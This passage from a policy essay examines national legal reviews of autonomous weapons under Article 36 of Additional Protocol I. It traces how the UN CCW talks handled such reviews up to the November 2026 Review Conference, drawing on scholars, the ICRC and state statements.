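Goussac and Liivoja previewed some of the thinking behind the document, which draws on the state submissions and on consultations with officials, industry, civil society and academics. They treat a legal review as one part of a larger decision. If the reviewers find that the normal use of a system would be unlawful, their advice should override any advice in favour of using it. If they find it lawful, the decision-maker can still reject it on ethical, technical or strategic grounds. Goussac and Liivoja also want states to plan carefully where reviews fit into faster purchasing, so that legal review keeps pace even when a programme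 is rushed.

### What shared practices could fix

Officials can use the same word to mean different things. In 2011 British military doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems with a human level of understanding, so under that definition no autonomous weapons existed. Boulanin notes that the American definition of 2012 could cover several weapons already in use. A shared glossary, one of the themes of the 2024 meeting, would make national practices easier to compare. It wouldn't settle whether a state has to review software that suggests targets, since that depends on how the state interprets Article 36. Goussac and Liivoja would partly avoid that question by focusing more on whether international law regulates any of a system's functions and less on whether the system counts as a "new weapon".

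Teams of lawyers and engineers address the shortage of specialist knowledge. Boulanin recommended some technical training for the lawyers and some legal training for the engineers, who could then take the law into account in their designs. A small ministry may struggle to find even one such engineer. Even a well-trained team may not know what result is good enough. Engineers can confirm that a system recognises the correct target 80 per cent of the time, but the rule on distinction doesn't set a minimum percentage. Boulanin thought that reviewers could decide this only case by case, depending on the target, the weapon's effects and the surroundings.

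Reviewing a weapon throughout its development also helps because lawyers who arrive late may find the design expensive to change. Written records from each stage help new reviewers learn which restrictions earlier reviewers imposed. But a state that buys a finished product has missed the early stages. Goussac and Liivoja add that buying military AI can resemble buying a service, because the software needs changes over time to stay safe and effective. Reviewing at more stages adds work for the same few reviewers.

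Industry could supply much of the missing evidence. Goussac and Liivoja note that companies may have extensive performance data from developing a weapon, but that contracts and proprietary rights can stop them from sharing it. In April 2024, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, suggested requiring manufacturers to conduct their own legal reviews in addition to those by states. This would help buyers with few engineers, but the manufacturer wants to sell the weapon, so the buyer would still need someone able to check its review. Germany's steering group, for example, doesn't rely only on what industry provides.

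Agreed triggers for another review would deal with software that changes after approval. Participants in Sydney in 2023 identified the difficulty of deciding which modifications require a new review, and where the reviewers' work ends and the field legal adviser's begins. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, an article from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, draws guidance from cyber weapons, which also change over time. A clear trigger still depends on the supplier telling the buyer what an update has changed, which is another reason to settle access to data in the contract.

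Independent reviewers may find it easier to resist a purchasing department that badly wants a weapon. Sweden has gone quite far towards independent review. Its reviewing delegation is separate from the government, although the government appoints its members, and the armed forces and other agencies must report all weapons projects to it. But the delegation can only advise, and the agency that requested a review can appeal to the government. Independence also doesn't show that reviews affect which weapons states adopt. The NGO Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, found a lack of evidence that national reviews had prevented states from adopting problematic weapons, though secrecy may partly explain this.

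Voluntary exchange is meant to spare each state from having to develop review methods alone. It also gives other governments some reassurance, even if they never see the results of a review, although each state decides what to present.

### Does a common method limit a state's choice?

Jevglevskaja reads Article 36 as leaving the form of the review to each state. The description of her book presents this as a strength, because a state can adopt the process "that best suits their organisational demands". Her later work with co-authors looks for practices that many states could share, which might seem to conflict with this flexibility.

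Boulanin wanted states to identify best practices, but he also stressed that no single model would suit all of them. These positions are compatible as long as the practices remain voluntary. He cites two writers on weapons reviews, Parks and McClelland, who also held that no single model would suit every state. McClelland argued that a uniform system would make it harder for a state to build the review into its own purchasing process. Parks thought that having a review programme mattered more than its form.

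Most of the practices discussed in Sydney can work in different kinds of office. A single official could review a state's weapons, provided that engineers answered the official's questions and the purchasing department asked for advice early enough. But a lawyer who has seen no test results can't "determine", as Article 36 requires, whether an autonomous weapon would be unlawful. Some of the shared practices therefore follow from the duty itself, however a state organizes its reviews.

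A conflict could still develop if the elements gain authority. Sanders and Cavdarski hope that the elements' "potential normative value" will grow as more people help draft them. States might then have to justify departing from the list, even if their own process works. Reviewers' independence could be contentious, since Germany's work inside the defence ministry and Sweden's do not. States that joined late could also reasonably object that a small group had set the standard for them.

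Even with a common method, two states could run the same tests on the same weapon and disagree about whether they may use it. Liivoja points out in his March 2024 post for the Lieber Institute that states interpret international law differently, and that this affects the outcomes of their reviews.

### Who takes part

Jevglevskaja counted twenty states as reviewing weapons. They include all six states at the 2015 Stockholm seminar and all but one, Singapore, of the eight at the 2024 Sydney meeting. Wolf, Sanders and colleagues describe the Sydney group as a community of "like-minded States". Bringing such states together is a sensible way to develop a method, because experienced reviewers know where the difficulties are. But it means these two meetings mostly helped states that already had a review process to improve it.

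Liivoja reports that Estonia and Finland formalised their review procedures while the UN talks were under way. Estonia was not on Jevglevskaja's list, and Finland was on it only because it had asserted that it complied. Liivoja thinks the talks encouraged interest in reviews more broadly but warns that it is hard to distinguish causation from correlation. Both countries belong to NATO, so they can ask allies that have experience with reviews.

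UNODA's *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024) describes a planned online portal where states can share information about their reviews. UNODA expected it to open in 2025. The portal could reach more governments, since it costs little to use and doesn't require an invitation. But officials won't look for it unless they know about the duty to review weapons, and states that don't conduct reviews have little to post. Training could help officials who lack this knowledge. GCSP's *Weapons Law and the Legal Review of Weapons 2025* (2025) describes a course that teaches lawyers, diplomats and other officials how to conduct a review.

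These measures do not pay for engineers or testing. At the UN event in October 2024, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC called for investment and financial support for countries that lack the means to review weapons. A state like the buyer of the tank-hunting munition would probably benefit more from that money than from another account of how Sweden or Australia reviews weapons, especially if the money paid for independent tests that several buyers could share.

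## Weapons reviews in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

When governments first met under the CCW to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, weapons reviews hardly came up. They became steadily more prominent in the consensus reports of 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. In her January 2024 post for the Lieber Institute, Jevglevskaja calls weapons reviews the one area where the talks have undeniably made some progress. Any state can block a decision in this forum, so the reports contain only what governments with very different aims can accept.

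### From early doubts to a guiding principle

According to the chair's report on the 2016 meeting, some delegations saw "limited value" in national reviews without common international standards. Jevglevskaja gives India as an example of a state that was sceptical of reviews in general, and China and Brazil as examples of states that doubted their usefulness for autonomous weapons.

Part of the resistance was political. Liivoja, who has attended the talks with academic and government delegations, recalls in his March 2024 post for the Lieber Institute that the states keenest on reviews were at first "dead set against" any binding measures. Praise for reviews therefore sounded like an argument that existing law was good enough. Governments that wanted a ban had reason to be wary, especially since few states were known to review weapons and even fewer published the results.

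The Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that has led the talks since 2017, found language that both camps could accept. It agreed that national reviews are "a useful tool" for assessing whether the law prohibits an autonomous weapon. It also adopted guiding principles, which the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019. Principle (e) repeats most of Article 36, but begins "In accordance with States' obligations under international law". This wording allowed states outside Additional Protocol I to accept the principle without taking on the protocol's duty to review weapons.

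Principle (e) also refers to any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" without mentioning autonomous weapons. Liivoja attributes this partly to convenience and partly to fears that naming them would acknowledge that they exist or make them seem legitimate. The principle created no new duties, so a state that had neglected Article 36 for decades could endorse it without changing its practice.

### What states offered, and what they do

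A few governments went into more detail in working papers. Argentina's April 2018 paper, *Strengthening of the Review Mechanisms of a New Weapon, Means or Methods of Warfare*, is among the sources Jevglevskaja cites for the possibility that many states rely on reviews by other countries. Australia described its own Article 36 process in its 2018 paper. The Netherlands and Switzerland wrote a joint paper on reviews.

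Argentina's paper proposed stronger review mechanisms, which would help where a state has no proper process or relies on someone else's. Australia's paper described its own process, which gives officials an example if they want to set one up. Australia could do this without revealing anything about a particular weapon, but no other state had to follow its example.

Delegates at the Group's March 2019 session referred to Article 36 so often that, as Jevglevskaja observed, a lay listener might have wrongly thought most of their governments conducted reviews. Those who rely on reviews as the main safeguard argue that existing law already forbids unlawful weapons and that reviews will stop states from adopting them. This argument holds only if the states that build or buy autonomous weapons review them. If Sweden's reviewers restrict a weapon to the open sea, that restriction doesn't bind another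 navy that buys the same weapon and never reviews it. Other governments can't easily find out whether a navy has reviewed the weapon.

### What the 2023 report asks of a review

The Group's 2023 report went further than the guiding principle because it dealt specifically with autonomous weapons and the quality of the review. Under the paragraph Liivoja quotes, reviews "must seek to assess" whether such systems can be used in conformity with international law. Reviewers should consider the system's technical performance, its intended use, and the tasks and types of targets it might be given. States could also improve their assessments by exchanging good practices.

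The list of things to consider is useful. In Jevglevskaja's example of a system that attacks hostile ships, a reviewer who looked closely at target types would have to ask how the software tells a warship from a fishing boat. But the words "as appropriate" let reviewers decide how much of the list applies, and the paragraph sets no minimum standard of testing.

The main test is also rather easy to pass. A munition that seeks out tanks may be *capable* of lawful use in an empty desert, even if it would be dangerous near a village, where it could hit tractors instead. Parties to the protocol must still apply the stricter test in Article 36 and determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful in "some or all circumstances".

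Under the paragraph, reviewers should also take "existing capacities and capabilities" into account, but the text does not specify whose. A government with few engineers could read this as permission to do less. Liivoja attributes the mild wording on exchanging information to worries about national security and commercial secrets.

### Reviews and new rules

The NGO Article 36 and the ICRC hold that national reviews can't replace limits that states agree on internationally. A review applies only the rules that already bind the state, plus any stricter policy of its own. If no rule forbids a type of weapon, the reviewers may have to approve it, perhaps with conditions. It took an international protocol to ban blinding lasers, for example, after the US Army had treated lasers as lawful.

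The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a binding instrument with prohibitions that go beyond existing law, including one on autonomous weapons designed or used to be triggered by people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that police forces, armed groups or criminals could end up with these weapons, and a review by the first army to buy them does little to prevent this.

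A second rule would limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are safer targets than objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the time the weapon strikes. Each state's reviewers now decide how to handle that risk, but the ICRC's rule would set a common approach for every state that accepted it.

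Article 36, an NGO that already doubted that reviews stop states from adopting problematic weapons, argues for a treaty in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025). It describes the Group's draft as a crucial basis for negotiations among a broad range of countries. Austria made a related argument in September 2026, warning that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Delegations had made a similar complaint about missing common standards ten years earlier.

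Liivoja replies that states can have both reviews and new rules. Reviewers apply whatever law binds their state, including any future treaty on autonomous weapons. If states banned unpredictable systems, someone would have to examine each system to decide whether it was predictable enough. Liivoja thinks new rules would have almost no effect without working national reviews.

Jevglevskaja similarly argued in her 2021 book that it was more urgent for states to implement their existing duty to review new weapons because new rules on autonomous weapons were unlikely in the near future. She also wrote that compliance with Article 36 was growing slowly while military technology was advancing at an accelerating pace.

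She and Liivoja also argued, in their December 2019 article *Balancing the Lopsided Debate on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that the talks neglected possible humanitarian benefits. As Jevglevskaja explains the idea in her book, autonomy could make weapons more accurate and help forces comply with the law when conditions change quickly. Russia made a similar argument at the 2026 preparatory meeting to oppose new restrictions.

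The possible benefits are a reason to be careful about banning every autonomous weapon, but the ICRC isn't asking for that. It accepts that attacks on warships or tanks carry much less risk. Testing has to establish whether a particular system is more accurate than the alternative, so the argument from benefits also depends on good reviews.

Liivoja's reply shows convincingly that a treaty would need reviews. He doesn't show, or claim, that reviews are enough without a treaty. The remaining dispute is whether there are autonomous weapons that no state should be free to approve, however well they perform in its own tests.

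### The Group's final text

The Group adopted its last report on 4 September 2026, after three years of work on "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning material that a later agreement could use. The parts on weapons reviews changed during the drafting.

Under the 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" review autonomous weapons "in addition to their legal obligations". They should also review later changes that significantly alter a system's likely effects or how it chooses and engages targets. The draft encouraged states to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to security and commercial secrecy. The provision on later changes would have helped states decide when a modified system needs another review.

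Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants at a January consultation objected to the draft's framing of weapons reviews as recommendations. The draft used the word "should", although reviews are already compulsory for every party to Additional Protocol I. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Group in March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called for a binding instrument and asked delegates to delete "in addition to their legal obligations".

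By September the wording was firmer. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the Group hours before the adoption that paragraph 37 dealt with legal reviews and used "must". It accepted the word only on the understanding that "must" reflected existing obligations and applied to each state according to its own. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its reading paragraph 37 gives it no new duty.

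Türkiye added that its acceptance didn't acknowledge the paragraphs as settled customary law. It is one of the few non-parties that Jevglevskaja lists as reviewing weapons, yet it had an obvious chance to say that custom requires reviews and took care not to. Its statement doesn't rule out a customary duty, but it fits her conclusion that *opinio juris* is missing.

A government's support for the text is also weak evidence that it reviews weapons. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) for 3 September, the first eleven governments to comment on the revised draft were broadly favourable. Five of them, South Korea, Portugal, Japan, Brazil and Armenia, are not among the twenty states that Jevglevskaja counted. Armenia specifically welcomed the fact that the draft still included legal reviews. The listener she imagined in 2019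 could have made the same mistake in 2026, although some of the five may review weapons without publicising it, or may have started since she counted.

The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, also removed a paragraph that could have given reviews more force. Under that paragraph in the December draft, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that they can't use lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. The paragraph would have spelled out what a state must do after a review finds a weapon unlawful in all circumstances. In den Bosch told delegates that some of them rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The ICRC already holds that a finding of illegality should prevent a purchase, but the Group's text no longer includes such a rule.

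The report's definition could affect what states have to review. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the parts to be "functionally integrated". The Chair said the new wording meant the same thing.

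Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under the old wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would fall outside the system if the battery can fire without that data. The new wording might include anything in a network of sensors and software that could contribute to an attack. Sari suggests that Article 36 could then require reviews of equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare in itself, and says it isn't clear whether states intended this.

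Sari's reading would strengthen the case for reviewing software that suggests targets. Jevglevskaja already thinks it may be cavalier to leave such software out. But a definition in a non-binding report can't change Article 36, and Türkiye described paragraph 25 as merely descriptive. The definition is also narrower than Article 36 in one respect, because it covers only systems that can kill. A state that used paragraph 25 to decide what to review could therefore miss non-lethal systems that Jevglevskaja thinks it must review.

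### The November decision

The Group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse its elements and decide how to continue the work. The conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m.

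The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. They haven't decided whether the instrument will be binding, and Løvold, who plainly wanted a treaty, says it has "no clear content".

The agreed phrase doesn't mention weapons reviews. If delegates build on the September elements, they will start with a paragraph that uses "must", though at least one state reads it as adding nothing to its obligations. They could still make reviews binding on states outside Additional Protocol I, or restore the rule against acquiring weapons that can't be used lawfully, but any delegation could block either change.

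Jevglevskaja's 2021 forecast has been correct so far. Until states agree on something else, reviewers will have to judge autonomous weapons under existing law, and Article 36 still binds the same states. Løvold expects governments that want strict limits to pursue them outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and each would still need a way to check its weapons against the new rules.
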